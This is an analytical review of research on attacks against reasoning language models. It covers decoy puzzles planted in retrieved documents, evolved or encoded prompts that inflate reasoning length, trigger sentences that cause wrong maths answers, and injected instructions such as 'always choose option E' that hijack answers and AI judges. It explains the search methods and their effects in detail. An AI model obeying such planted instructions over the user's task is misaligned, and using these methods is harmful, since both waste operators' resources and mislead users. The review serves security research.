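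The reported maximum increase of 26.1 times compares DeepSeek-R1's longest output before and after the attack on the MATH competition problems. It depends on an unusually short baseline, since R1 averaged 355 tokens on the original problems in this test but 1,259 on the same data set in the paper's transfer test. A better guide is the average increase when the researchers repeated the search ten times with different starting problems, which was about 11-fold on two sets of school maths problems and 8-fold on MATH. The attack had less effect on some models in the main test. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average on SVAMP, one of the school maths sets, rose only from 455 tokens to 594.

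The hesitation words seem to improve the search, but it is hard to tell by how much. On MATH, a score with *α* = 0.7 produced 18,315 tokens on average, compared with 6,258 for length alone. On the school maths set GSM8K, however, *α* = 0.5 produced only 567 tokens, compared with 1,535 for length alone. Results were more consistent in a separate test of different word lists, where the full list beat length alone on all three data sets and a list of random words did worse than length alone. But length alone reached 15,611 tokens on MATH in that test, more than twice its result in the first, so chance or differences in set-up have a large effect.

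Attackers can also run this search on a cheap model. Wang, Cao and colleagues evolved problems on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and sent them unchanged to the four larger models. On SVAMP, average output rose by a factor of 2.3 to 8.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 737 tokens on these problems, more than on problems evolved on Gemini itself.

### Searching in numbers instead of words

The smallest possible change to a prompt is to replace one token, and even that can change the output abruptly. This makes it hard for a search to tell whether it is getting closer to a good prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues get around this by searching in a space where small steps are possible. Inside a model, each token corresponds to a list of numbers called an embedding. With 4,096 numbers per token, a 20-token prompt corresponds to 81,920 numbers, too many to search by trial and error. ThinkTrap varies just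 20 numbers, written *z*, and expands them with a fixed random matrix *A*:

*E* = *Az*.

The attack cuts *E* into 20 pieces and replaces each piece with the token whose embedding is nearest. The attacker can't see the target's embeddings, so they use an open model's embedding table instead. They send the resulting text to the target and record the output's length. An optimiser called CMA-ES, which needs no gradients from the target, draws a batch of candidate *z* values from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates that gave the longest outputs.

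On Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and two other models, a search with a budget of 10,000 tokens found a prompt that produced more than 4,000 tokens of output. That budget covers only two outputs of the maximum length, so most of the failed candidates must have been short. The search cost about two cents on DeepSeek-R1 and ten cents on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On privately hosted servers, a few such prompts per minute cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal.

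ThinkTrap generally produced longer outputs than four rival methods, although one of them did better on Llama 3.2 when the budget was very small. One rival is labeled "Decoy Problem", with a citation to Kumar and colleagues, but it consists of 20 broad questions on subjects such as economics and philosophy, sent to the model directly. It includes no puzzle planted in a document and no search, so the result does not show that ThinkTrap beats ICL-Evolve. Outputs were also capped at 4,096 tokens, so a prompt that just reaches the cap gets the same result as one that would run ten times as long. ICL-Evolve's average on o1 was more than three times the cap.

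ThinkTrap's prompts transferred less well than the evolved puzzles. Li, Wang and colleagues developed prompts on a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, then tried them on other models. Other Llama models and most unrelated models produced fewer than 800 tokens, while models trained on the same R1 outputs often exceeded 4,096. The weakness seems to come from that training data rather than from the Llama design. A puzzle with many steps is laborious for any model that attempts it, whereas ThinkTrap's strings of tokens probably exploit quirks of particular models.

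Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) also search for short prompts that keep a model from stopping, in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*. Their evolutionary search builds prompts from three to seven English-like tokens and scores each prompt by output length, with penalties for longer prompts and early stopping. On Phi-3, the average output was 1.39 times the model's context window, the amount of text it can normally handle at once. A second attacker, a small network trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, reached 2.70 times. These attacks lengthen any kind of output, including visible rambling, and don't depend on the model reasoning.

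### Adding a phrase to the question

In Li, Huang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker controls a browser extension or a list of suggested prompts and slips a short phrase into the user's own question. The phrase encourages the model to examine the problem more thoroughly. One language model merges it smoothly into the question, and another, GPT-4o, writes new phrases after seeing the earlier ones and their scores. DeepSeek-R1 does the scoring. For a question *x* and its altered version *u*, the score is

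*S*(*u*) = *α* × *R*(*u*) / *R*(*x*) + *β* × *C*(*u*, *x*),

where *C* is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The weights *α* and *β* set how much extra reasoning the attacker would trade for a matching answer.

As in ICL-Evolve, new phrases can become too alike, so after each round the program takes the 40 best and keeps the 30 that differ most in meaning, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The paper describes taking these embeddings from inside GPT-4o, but OpenAI does not give outsiders access to them, so they presumably came from another model. With up to 1,500 candidates and probably a few thousand tokens for each, the search would use several million tokens, far more than ThinkTrap uses.

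On MathQA, POT multiplied the number of reasoning tokens by 8.3 on o1, 7.8 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 6.1 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to work step by step increased the number by less than a factor of two. With POT, reasoning grew by more than 20% on about nine questions in ten, and accuracy fell by about four points. In a separate transfer test on the same data set, also with DeepSeek-R1 as the scoring model, the figure for o1 was 6.0 rather than 8.3, which suggests how much these results can vary.

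The amplification factor also understates how much POT adds to the token bill on hard questions. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, o1's reasoning grew to only 3.1 times its normal length. But o1 already needed 6,272 tokens for these problems, so the attack added about 13,000 tokens per question, compared with about 5,300 on MathQA.

### Training a model to write the puzzles

Kumar and colleagues considered training a model to write decoys but chose in-context learning because it required fewer resources. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) describes an attack that does use training, with reinforcement learning teaching a model to write short puzzles. Across its tests, these puzzles caused six to seven times as much reasoning as ordinary questions, but only 1.56 times as much as unaltered AIME 2024 problems, which caused 12,338 reasoning tokens on average. An attacker could therefore get nearly two-thirds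 of the reasoning tokens by copying problems from a published competition.

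## What does an attacker gain by knowing the question or the document?

An attacker who knows which document a model will read can write text that is harder to filter out. An attacker who knows the user's question can build extra work into it, so the model can't easily ignore that work. But attacks that use either kind of knowledge don't reliably make a model reason for longer. In one comparison, o1 used about four times as many reasoning tokens with a puzzle in a general template as with one fitted to the page.

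Two similar terms describe what an attacker doesn't know. In a query-agnostic attack, the attacker writes the text without knowing the user's question. In a context-agnostic attack, they insert the same general text into any document. An attack can be query-agnostic without being context-agnostic. For example, someone who edits an article about missions to Mars knows the article but not what readers will ask a chatbot about it.

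### Triggers for any question

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for short sentences that cause errors when added to any maths problem. Their method, CatAttack, adapts an automated search for jailbreaks and uses three models. An attacker model, GPT-4o, adds a sentence to the beginning or end of a problem. A proxy target model tries to solve the altered problem, and a judge model compares its answer with the correct one. If the proxy answers correctly, the attacker revises the sentence and tries again. A self-criticism step is meant to catch revisions that change the problem's meaning.

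The proxy was DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the same family as the target, DeepSeek-R1. Searching on R1 would have been slow and expensive. A proxy that doesn't reason at length is quicker to test, but *ReasoningBomb* points out that the attacker still has to wait for its full answer.

Rajeev and colleagues started with 2,000 problems and dropped 382 that V3 answered wrongly without any attack. They attacked each of the remaining 1,618 up to 20 times, and for 574 of them, or 35%, they found an altered version that V3 answered wrongly. When they gave those 574 altered problems to R1, it answered 114 wrongly, or 20%.

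They then checked R1's errors by hand. Only about 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning, and R1's answer really was wrong in about 80% of those. If these shares apply to all 114, about 55 genuine errors remain, or 3.4% of the 1,618 problems.

A search like this would find some wrong answers even if the added phrases did nothing. Suppose V3 had a 2% chance of making a mistake on each attempt, whatever the phrase. The chance of at least one mistake in 20 attempts would be

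1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%,

which is close to the 35% in the experiment. The 2% is only an illustration, since V3's actual rate of accidental errors on these problems is unknown. A control with 20 harmless rewordings of each problem would have measured it, but Rajeev and colleagues do not report one.

Up to this point, the attacker knew every question. To find query-agnostic triggers, people looked through the successful phrases for ones that did not depend on a particular problem. They chose three: advice about saving part of one's earnings, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a wrong number as the answer.

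In one example, V3 apparently treated such a sentence as a condition of the problem. A shop costs $25,000 to open and $1,500 a month to run, and the owner recovers the opening cost in ten months, so the monthly revenue must be $4,000. When the advice to save 20% of earnings was added, V3 answered $4,625, which is correct if the owner sets aside a fifth of the monthly profit before repaying the opening cost.

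Another example seems to be printed with its two answers swapped. It shows the trigger changing the model's answer for a man's weight from 171.43 to 160 pounds, but 160 is correct. The trigger suggested 175, so it probably changed the answer from 160 to 171.43.

### Did the error rate triple?

Rajeev and colleagues tested the three triggers by adding them to 225 problems from nine sources. They ran R1 and a smaller model distilled from it on the original and altered versions. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, which The Decoder's *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* reported as a tripling.

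The 4.5% counts a problem as failed if any of the three triggers led to a wrong answer. R1 therefore had three chances to fail with the triggers, while the 1.5% appears to be its error rate for a single attempt without them. If it had three independent attempts at each original problem, the chance of at least one error would be

1 − (1 − 0.015)³ = 1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4%.

Three extra chances could therefore account for nearly all of the increase. The same holds for the distilled model, as the table shows. Its baseline of 2.8% is its combined error rate, 8.0%, divided by 2.83, the ratio between the two.

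| | DeepSeek-R1 | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without triggers | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Savings advice | 1.7 times baseline | 1.94 times baseline |
| Cat fact | 1.0 times baseline | 1.24 times baseline |
| Wrong number | 2.0 times baseline | 1.24 times baseline |
| Error with any of the three triggers | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Three attempts without triggers, if independent | 4.4% | 8.2% |

The attempts are probably not independent. Some problems are harder than others, so an error on one attempt makes an error on the next more likely. If R1 always failed the same problems, three attempts without triggers would produce the same 1.5% as one attempt. The fair comparison is therefore between 1.5% and 4.4%.

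The results for single triggers allow a rough estimate of how much the triggers raised R1's error rate. R1's error rates with the three triggers were about 2.6%, 1.5% and 3.0%. If those errors had been independent, R1 would have made an error with at least one trigger on 6.9% of problems. The actual figure was 4.5%, so R1 must often have failed on the same problems with different triggers. With the same overlap, three attempts without triggers would produce errors on about 2.9% of problems. On this estimate, the triggers multiplied R1's error rate by about 1.6, which is also the average increase for the three triggers tested singly.

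Even this estimate depends on how Rajeev and colleagues computed the baseline. They say they calculated it over ten runs per question, but elsewhere they report six runs of each original and altered problem. They also don't specify whether 1.5% is the average error rate per run or the share of problems with an error in any run. If it is the share with any error, R1 had more chances to fail in the baseline than under attack, and the tripling would understate the attack's effect. An average seems more likely, because otherwise R1 would have made almost no errors on any single run, even though some problems came from mathematical olympiads.

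Also, 1.5% of 225 problems is about three and 4.5% is about ten, so a few answers changing by chance could alter the result considerably.

According to the abstract, the cat fact alone more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The single-trigger results do not support this, assuming they are in the same order as the paper's list of triggers. The cat fact had no effect on R1 and raised the distilled model's error rate by about a quarter. The wrong number had the largest effect on R1, as the paper claims, but the savings advice affected the distilled model more than the wrong number did.

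Rajeev and colleagues also measured whether the triggers lengthened the models' responses. With a trigger, the response was more than 1.5 times its original length in 28% of cases on R1, 26% on o1, 17% on o3-mini and 42% on the distilled model. It more than doubled in 16% of cases on R1 and 10% on o1. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs, which is large for reasoning models. Rajeev and colleagues do not report how often a second run of the unaltered problem was that much longer, so it is unclear how much the triggers added. For o1 and o3-mini, this version reports response lengths but no error rates.

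### The July 2025 revision and newer models

Rajeev and colleagues posted the first version in March 2025 and a revision in July. In a late-July news post, *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, the machine-learning tools company Weights & Biases reported that the triggers made some models up to 700% more likely to give wrong answers on 1,000 problems from GSM8K. The tests also covered some simple defences and ordinary chat models such as Mistral and Phi-4. Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat* reports the same maximum and lists DeepSeek V3, Qwen 3 and Phi-4 among the models. The main changes from the first version are therefore a larger and easier set of problems, more models, and a headline figure for the worst case instead of R1.

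The 700% figure is hard to interpret without the underlying error rates. The first version described a tripling as an increase of more than 300%, although it is an increase of 200%, so 700% could mean seven or eight times the original rate. Current models also find GSM8K easy, so a sevenfold increase could be a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 3.5%, which is only three more wrong answers per hundred questions.

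Collinear AI's *CatAttack*, the code that accompanies the paper, has example settings of 1,000 GSM8K problems and six runs per trigger. These would produce 6,000 answers per trigger, compared with 1,350 in the first version, so chance would matter much less. A larger sample does not correct for counting an attack as successful when any of three triggers works, so that combined figure still needs to be compared with three attempts on the unaltered problem.

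No independent group seems to have published a test of these three triggers on newer models, but recent studies have tested other irrelevant text. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam and tested 38 models. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as those with no reasoning mode. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), adding two irrelevant details to Bangla school maths problems lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. Both results suggest that irrelevant text can still lower the accuracy of fairly recent models, but neither shows that one fixed sentence works on any question, as CatAttack claims.

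### Fitting the puzzle to the document

An attacker who edits a web page knows what is on it, and Kumar and colleagues tested whether using that knowledge makes a decoy more effective. Their context-agnostic attack uses the general template, which tells the model to solve the puzzle first. For the context-aware attack, they identified facts in the document that most questions would depend on and presented the puzzle as a way to reach those facts. Neither version uses the reader's question, so both are query-agnostic.

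In the Mars example, the fitted text describes a landing simulation and presents the puzzle as a way to work out the simulation's result. The model used 384 reasoning tokens with the original article, 5,888 with the fitted puzzle and 10,624 with the general template.

The table shows average reasoning tokens over five questions. The "with search" versions use decoys from ICL-Evolve, and the amplification factors are calculated from the token counts.

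| Attack | Tokens on o1 | Factor on o1 | Tokens on DeepSeek-R1 | Factor on DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 751 | 1.0 | 711 | 1.0 |
| Context-aware | 1,711 | 2.3 | 1,868 | 2.6 |
| Context-agnostic | 7,313 | 9.7 | 2,872 | 4.0 |
| Context-aware, with search | 5,850 | 7.8 | 6,980 | 9.8 |
| Context-agnostic, with search | 13,555 | 18.1 | 7,489 | 10.5 |

For DeepSeek-R1, Kumar and colleagues print factors of 4.8 for the context-aware attack without search and 5.9 with it, but the factors calculated from their token counts are 2.6 and 9.8. By the printed factors, the context-aware attack did better than the general template before the search and much worse after it. By the token counts, the general template did better both times, but its lead after the search was only 7%, too small to mean anything with five questions. The counts are probably right, because they match all the other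 factors in the table, but they could contain a misprint.

The comparison on o1 has a smaller flaw. The prompts without an attack averaged 7,899 input tokens, while those with three of the four attacks averaged more than 11,000. On DeepSeek-R1, the same attacks added only a few hundred input tokens. The o1 baseline may therefore have been measured on shorter versions of the pages, although this alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 18.

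The general template probably makes the model use more tokens because the model has to solve the puzzle whatever the user asks, if it follows the instruction. With a fitted puzzle, the model has a reason to work only if the answer seems to depend on the puzzle's result. If a user asks when people first landed on Mars, the model does not need the result of a landing simulation, so it can leave the puzzle unfinished. Kumar and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

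On o1, the search multiplied the reasoning caused by the context-aware attack by 3.4, compared with 1.9 for the context-agnostic attack. An attacker who wants to fit the puzzle to the page can therefore use a better puzzle to make up for some of the reasoning lost by doing so.

Fitted text is harder to remove because the facts and the puzzle are in the same sentences. A general puzzle about states and rewards stands out in an article on space travel, so a filter can delete it without touching the rest. Deleting a fitted puzzle may also delete facts that the model needs. The attacker then loses the extra reasoning but may still cause a wrong answer, as happened in Kumar and colleagues' filtering test.

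The model itself may also notice that a puzzle doesn't belong. In a test with a murder mystery, one wording of the instructions often led the model to treat the puzzle as inappropriate and answer from the story alone. With another wording, the model treated the combination as strange but still worked through the whole puzzle. An attacker who uses a general template therefore depends heavily on giving the model a convincing reason to solve the puzzle.

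The context-aware attack takes more effort because the attacker has to write new text for each document. Kumar and colleagues consider this attack best suited to pages that many people's chatbots will retrieve. The general template takes almost no effort to reuse, and it added only about 340 tokens to each prompt.

*ReasoningBomb* counts long inputs as a weakness of this attack because they lower the number of output tokens per input token. This ratio matters to an attacker who sends the whole prompt, but much less to one who plants text on a web page, because that attacker doesn't pay for the model to read the page.

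### Building the work into the question

Models can sometimes ignore a decoy because they don't need it to answer the question. *ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gets around this by encoding parts of the question itself, so the model has to decode them, or at least guess them, before it can tell what the user wants.

Their program chooses a share *ρ* of the letters and digits in the question. If *S* is the set of characters that it could encode, the number it encodes is

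*k* = ⌈*ρ* × |*S*|⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. It looks up each chosen character's number in ASCII, a standard code for text, and rewrites that number in a randomly chosen base between 2 and 36, excluding 10. For example, the letter "d" has the number 100, which is 202 in base 7, because 2 × 49 + 0 × 7 + 2 = 100. A note at the end of the prompt explains how to reverse the process.

This attack requires control over the question. A user who wants to overload a free service has that control because they write the question themselves. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also encode parts of a public document, which would not require knowing the question, but they report results only for encoded questions.

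They compared their attack with Kumar and colleagues' general template on two sets of competition maths problems and two sets of programming tasks. The table gives the average output length in tokens for one set of each kind, with accuracy in brackets. The lengths include both the reasoning and the final answer.

| Test and model | No attack | Fixed decoy | Encoded characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), o3 | 769 (97.6%) | 951 (97.0%) | 2,153 (97.6%) |
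| HumanEval, o3-mini | 839 (97.0%) | 9,200 (95.7%) | 2,999 (96.3%) |
| HumanEval, QwQ-32B | 2,823 (97.0%) | 8,988 (73.8%) | 5,266 (97.0%) |
| HumanEval, Qwen3-32B | 3,413 (97.6%) | 7,540 (65.9%) | 5,535 (97.6%) |
| AIME 2025 (maths), o3 | 9,992 (83.3%) | 9,339 (81.0%) | 13,630 (87.5%) |
| AIME 2025, o3-mini | 6,467 (70.8%) | 9,927 (66.7%) | 10,135 (65.0%) |
| AIME 2025, QwQ-32B | 16,031 (71.3%) | 19,204 (60.8%) | 17,276 (67.5%) |
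| AIME 2025, Qwen3-32B | 16,164 (70.0%) | 13,665 (63.3%) | 17,970 (64.2%) |

Encoding the question made the output longer in every case, by a factor of 1.1 to 3.6 across the four tests. For o3 on HumanEval, the longer output raised the waiting time from 17 to 36 seconds. Accuracy hardly changed on the programming tasks. On AIME 2025, it fell by four to six points for three of the models and rose by four for o3, though the set has only 30 problems.

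Zhu and colleagues conclude that o3 recognised the fixed decoy and dismissed it. The decoy lengthened o3's output by 24% on both programming tests and by 8% on one maths test, but shortened it by 7% on the other. It did more damage to the answers of the two open models. On BigCodeBench, the harder programming test, it cut QwQ-32B's accuracy from 63.3% to 15.3% and Qwen3-32B's from 64.7% to 22.0%. A user would soon notice such a drop, so the decoy fails as a slowdown attack on these models.

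However, Zhu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and the decoy did better in their results than this summary suggests. It produced longer outputs than encoding in 8 of the 16 combinations of model and test. On o3-mini, the decoy made HumanEval outputs 11 times as long and lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, while encoding made them 3.6 times as long.

Their tests also put the decoy at a disadvantage. Kumar and colleagues designed it for questions that depend on a retrieved document, which give the model a reason to read the surrounding text closely. A maths problem or programming task is complete on its own, so a model can safely ignore a "retrieved" puzzle next to it. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on questions with a relevant document, the decoy made GPT-5, a newer model than o3, use 5 to 20 times as many reasoning tokens. It is therefore doubtful that more capable models ignore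 fixed decoys in general.

The type of task may also explain part of the open models' loss of accuracy. Kumar and colleagues' template includes an instruction to put a small hint about the puzzle's result in the final answer. An extra word is harmless in a prose answer but can stop a program from running. If Zhu and colleagues kept that instruction, some of the failures could come from the hint breaking the code rather than from faulty reasoning. This would fit the results, where the open models lost between 23 and 48 points on programming and between 4 and 11 on maths.

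The encoding attack depends heavily on its explanatory note. Without the note, Qwen3-32B's average output on BigCodeBench fell from 7,739 tokens to 5,347, almost the same as the 5,290 it produced with no attack. Zhu and colleagues think the models stopped converting numbers and guessed the missing letters from the rest of the word. Encoding more characters lengthened the output only up to about half of the characters the program could encode, while accuracy tended to fall.

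The note and the encoded characters also make the attack easy to see, since anyone who looked at the prompt would notice strings of numbers in the middle of words. Zhu and colleagues still call it stealthy because the answers stay correct. A slowdown attack through a retrieved page doesn't change the user's question.

There is better evidence that knowing the question helps attackers cause wrong answers. With eight examples in the prompt, the advICL attack on those examples succeeded more often on known questions than on unseen ones in all four tasks, though this result is only for LLaMA-7B, an older model.

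CatAttack provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. About 10% of the phrases that had misled V3 on a particular problem caused a genuine error on R1, compared with error rates of 1.5% to 3.0% for the general triggers. But the search had selected problems on which V3 could fail, so R1 would probably have made more errors on them anyway.

None of these studies ran the same slowdown attack with and without knowledge of the question. POT, which adds a phrase to a known question, lengthened o1's reasoning by roughly as much as Kumar and colleagues' general template did. The two results are not directly comparable, because POT's is for maths word problems and the template's is for factual questions with long documents.

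## When does an inserted task make a model answer wrongly?

A model answers wrongly mainly when the inserted task comes with an instruction that conflicts with the user's task and the model follows that instruction. A long inserted task can also make the model reach its output limit before it answers, or leave extra text in an answer that has to fit a strict format. Most of the evidence comes from tests of five kinds of puzzle on six reasoning models, which Zhang and colleagues at Amazon published in October 2025.

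### Puzzles paired with a wrong answer

The puzzles were competition maths problems, competition programming problems, logic puzzles, bracket-matching exercises and randomly generated arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues rated the arithmetic as easy and the logic puzzles as hard, but these ratings are rough. The arithmetic involves taking the remainder of a square root, even though square roots usually aren't whole numbers, while the logic puzzle they print has only two houses, two people and two pets.

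Each puzzle came with an instruction about the final answer, which for multiple-choice questions was to always choose option E. A model could solve the puzzle and still answer the user's question correctly, but if it also followed the instruction, its answer would be wrong unless E happened to be correct.

The table shows accuracy in percent without an attack, then the lowest and highest accuracy across the five kinds of puzzle. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit, and BFCL V3 tests whether it calls software tools correctly. In JudgeLM, the model decides which of two answers is better.

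| Model | MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | MATH-500 (maths) | IFEval (instructions) | BFCL V3 (tool use) | JudgeLM (judging) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0 → 84.9–89.9 | 98.0 → 69.2–95.7 | 93.1 → 85.2–91.4 | 55.3 → 52.5–53.7 | 85.0 → 79.9–83.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 → all below 1 | 96.1 → below 1–3.5 | 88.0 → 8.1–44.5 | 49.8 → 9.2–44.2 | 70.5 → below 1–1.2 |
| Llama-8B distilled from R1 | 63.2 → 17.1–58.8 | 87.2 → 56.7–77.9 | 56.4 → 10.2–44.4 | 32.9 → 20.2–27.3 | 54.0 → 1.9–20.9 |
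| Qwen-3-4B | 80.3 → 7.9–23.1 | 93.4 → 5.7–55.4 | 83.0 → 24.2–47.6 | 56.4 → 34.5–52.7 | 68.9 → below 1–2.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84.0 → below 1–12.8 | 94.4 → 8.5–31.5 | 85.0 → 29.2–43.7 | 55.6 → 36.3–49.2 | 71.2 → below 1–2.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 74.9 → 2.8–15.1 | 91.2 → 8.3–38.3 | 43.3 → 14.0–26.0 | 28.0 → 18.8–21.0 | 60.8 → below 1–4.3 |

All six models date from the first half of 2025, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models. But models of the same generation can differ widely. On general knowledge, R1 lost nearly all its accuracy with every kind of puzzle, while Claude lost between 9 and 14 points.

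Even Claude's smaller loss of accuracy may not come from following the planted instructions. Zhang and colleagues had a language model check each output for signs of distraction, and it flagged at most 6% of Claude's general-knowledge answers. It flagged none with ordinary injections, which contained no puzzle, but accuracy still fell by 10 points on general knowledge and 18 on maths. The inserted text may have caused subtler errors, or the clean and attacked scores may not be fully comparable. Claude's clean score of 99.0% on general knowledge seems high, as it is 10 points above R1's.

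Claude also often worked on a puzzle and still answered correctly. With logic puzzles inserted into maths problems, the checker flagged 86.9% of its answers as distracted, but 69.2% of its answers were correct. At least 56% were therefore both distracted and correct (86.9 + 69.2 − 100 = 56.1). In those cases, the attack caused extra work without causing an error, which is what an attacker trying to slow the model down wants.

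Qwen-3-4B held up better than the larger Qwen-3-8B on general knowledge, where it did better with all five kinds of puzzle. On the other benchmarks, the two models held up about equally well. Zhang and colleagues describe the smaller model as consistently more robust, but across all 25 comparisons it had the higher accuracy in 13 and the larger model in 10, while both were below 1% in the other two.

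On average, the attacks reduced accuracy least on tool-use tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the structured developer instructions in these tasks are harder to override. The models also had less accuracy to lose, because even the best completed only 56% of these tasks without an attack. R1 was an exception. Inserted coding puzzles cut its tool-use accuracy from 49.8% to 9.2%.

### Does the puzzle matter, or only the instruction?

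Zhang and colleagues argue that their attack exploits the model's chain of reasoning. They found that simple puzzles could do as much damage as hard ones, and suggest that the reasoning tokens themselves disrupt the model. But all five kinds of puzzle came with a planted instruction, which could also explain the result.

Their ordinary injections help distinguish between the two explanations. These attacks used the same kind of instruction without a puzzle, sometimes padded with blank space or preceded by a claim that the original task was finished. On general knowledge, they cut R1's accuracy to below 1%, as the puzzles did. They also cut Qwen-3-8B's accuracy to 1.6% and Qwen-3-4B's to 15.3%, within the range of the scores with puzzles.

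Scores this low suggest that the models followed the instruction. MMLU questions normally have four options, so a model that lost track of the question and guessed would still score about 25%. A model scores below 1% only if it chooses a wrong answer almost every time, as it would if it always chose option E. The checker flagged all of R1's answers to these ordinary injections as distracted.

R1 may have been at a particular disadvantage because Zhang and colleagues put the real task in the system prompt, the part of the prompt reserved for the developer, and the attack in the user's message. DeepSeek advises R1 users to avoid system prompts and put all instructions in the user's message. NVIDIA's page for R1-0528, a later version, lists support for system prompts as a change. R1 could evidently read the real task, since it scored well without an attack, but it may have given more weight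 to the user's message. Zhang and colleagues used a custom prompt format for R1, so it is hard to tell how much the placement affected its results.

Irrelevant text does much less damage when it contains no instruction. CatAttack's triggers raised R1's error rate by a few points at most. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most models kept their accuracy on short logic problems when 32 irrelevant rules were added, and several still answered every problem correctly with 128. However, the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter R1 model fell to 65% with 64 rules, so large amounts of irrelevant text can harm some models even without a planted instruction.

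### Where puzzles do extra damage

On some benchmarks, a puzzle lowered accuracy much more than the instruction alone did. The table compares accuracy under ordinary injections and under coding puzzles.

| Model | IFEval, ordinary | IFEval, coding | Tool use, ordinary | Tool use, coding | Maths, ordinary | Maths, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.7 | 91.4 | 53.4 | 53.5 | 80.3 | 73.1 |
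| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.7 | 8.1 | 46.2 | 9.2 | below 1 | 3.5 |
| Llama-8B distilled from R1 | 53.3 | 10.2 | 33.8 | 20.2 | 70.5 | 56.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 49.0 | 24.2 | 56.6 | 40.2 | 6.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 42.5 | 29.2 | 55.4 | 36.3 | 9.2 | 31.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 26.8 | 15.8 | 21.9 | 20.1 | 8.1 | 38.3 |

On IFEval, coding puzzles did more damage than ordinary injections to every model except Claude. On tool use, ordinary injections barely affected the two Qwen models, while coding puzzles lowered their scores by 16 and 19 points. An instruction to give a wrong answer can't explain these losses, because both attacks included one.

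Much of the damage on IFEval probably comes from models that never finished. Zhang and colleagues limited the open models to 32,768 tokens. With coding puzzles, the distilled Llama model averaged 28,718 tokens on IFEval, compared with 2,110 without an attack. If the runs that finished were of normal length, the share *p* that hit the limit would be

*p* = (28,718 − 2,110) / (32,768 − 2,110) ≈ 0.87.

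The other 13% would then give about 7% overall accuracy at the model's usual success rate, close to the 10.2% it scored. The same calculation for Qwen-3-4B gives a share of about 61%.

The temperature setting may have made these runaway outputs more common. The open models ran at temperature 0, so they always generated the most probable next token. Qwen's documentation warns against this for reasoning because it can cause endless repetition, and DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 for the R1 series for the same reason. The clean runs used the same setting and stayed short, so it would have caused runaway outputs only in combination with the puzzles.

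Extra text in the answer can also cause a failure. If the model includes a solution to an inserted programming problem, the answer can break a word limit or layout rule even if the rest of it is fine. Extra text can similarly make a tool call unreadable to the program that receives it.

Neither explanation clearly accounts for R1's fall to 8.1% on IFEval. Its outputs averaged only 1,618 tokens, and the checker flagged none of them as distracted. Either the checker missed the distraction or the puzzles lowered R1's score in some other way.

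On maths, three of the models show the opposite pattern. Qwen-3-4B scored 55.4% with coding puzzles but 6.0% with ordinary injections. The checker flagged 19% of its answers as distracted with the puzzles and 97% with the ordinary injections, so the model usually ignored the coding puzzle along with its instruction. A puzzle can therefore weaken an attack, perhaps because a programming exercise looks out of place in a maths problem while a bare instruction does not.

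The results suggest that the planted instruction causes most of the errors when a task has one short answer, and that the puzzle matters more when the answer has to meet a format or the model can run out of tokens. Zhang and colleagues did not test this directly by using the same puzzles without any instruction about the final answer.

Other attacks do seem to exploit reasoning more directly. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) found that text imitating a model's own reasoning sometimes made newer open-weight models carry out a harmful objective. The models never did so when the same objective was written in an ordinary user's voice.

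### Does it matter where the puzzle is?

Zhang and colleagues tested each puzzle at the start, middle and end of the user's message. Accuracy fell by an average of 48.7% when the puzzle was at the start, 52.5% in the middle and 60.4% at the end. These are probably relative losses, because the losses in their main results average about 42 percentage points. The end was the most harmful position for every kind of puzzle except bracket matching, for which the middle was slightly more harmful.

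An inserted puzzle does more damage at the end of the prompt than at the start. This has been attributed to a recency bias, meaning that the models give too much weight to the last instruction they read. But moving a puzzle from the end to the start removed only about a fifth of the damage, so an attacker who can't choose where their text appears can still do most of the damage.

The abstract gives the largest drop in accuracy as 60%, which appears to be this average for puzzles at the end. Individual models lost far more. For instance, R1's accuracy on maths fell from 96.1% to below 1% with logic puzzles.

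### An AI judge with a puzzle in one answer

Planted tasks are a natural problem for AI judges, which have to read text from people who want a particular verdict. In Zhang and colleagues' example, one answer asks for a higher score if the judge solves a maths problem. Solving the problem has no bearing on which answer is better, but a judge that accepts the condition will favour the attacker.

R1 gave the correct verdict on 70.5% of pairs without an attack, but on no more than 1.2% with any kind of puzzle. Both Qwen models and Phi-4-reasoning-mini also fell below 5%. Ordinary injections again reduced accuracy by a similar amount, to 2.6% for R1 and about 1% or less for both Qwen models. Claude fell from 85.0% to between 79.9% and 83.4%.

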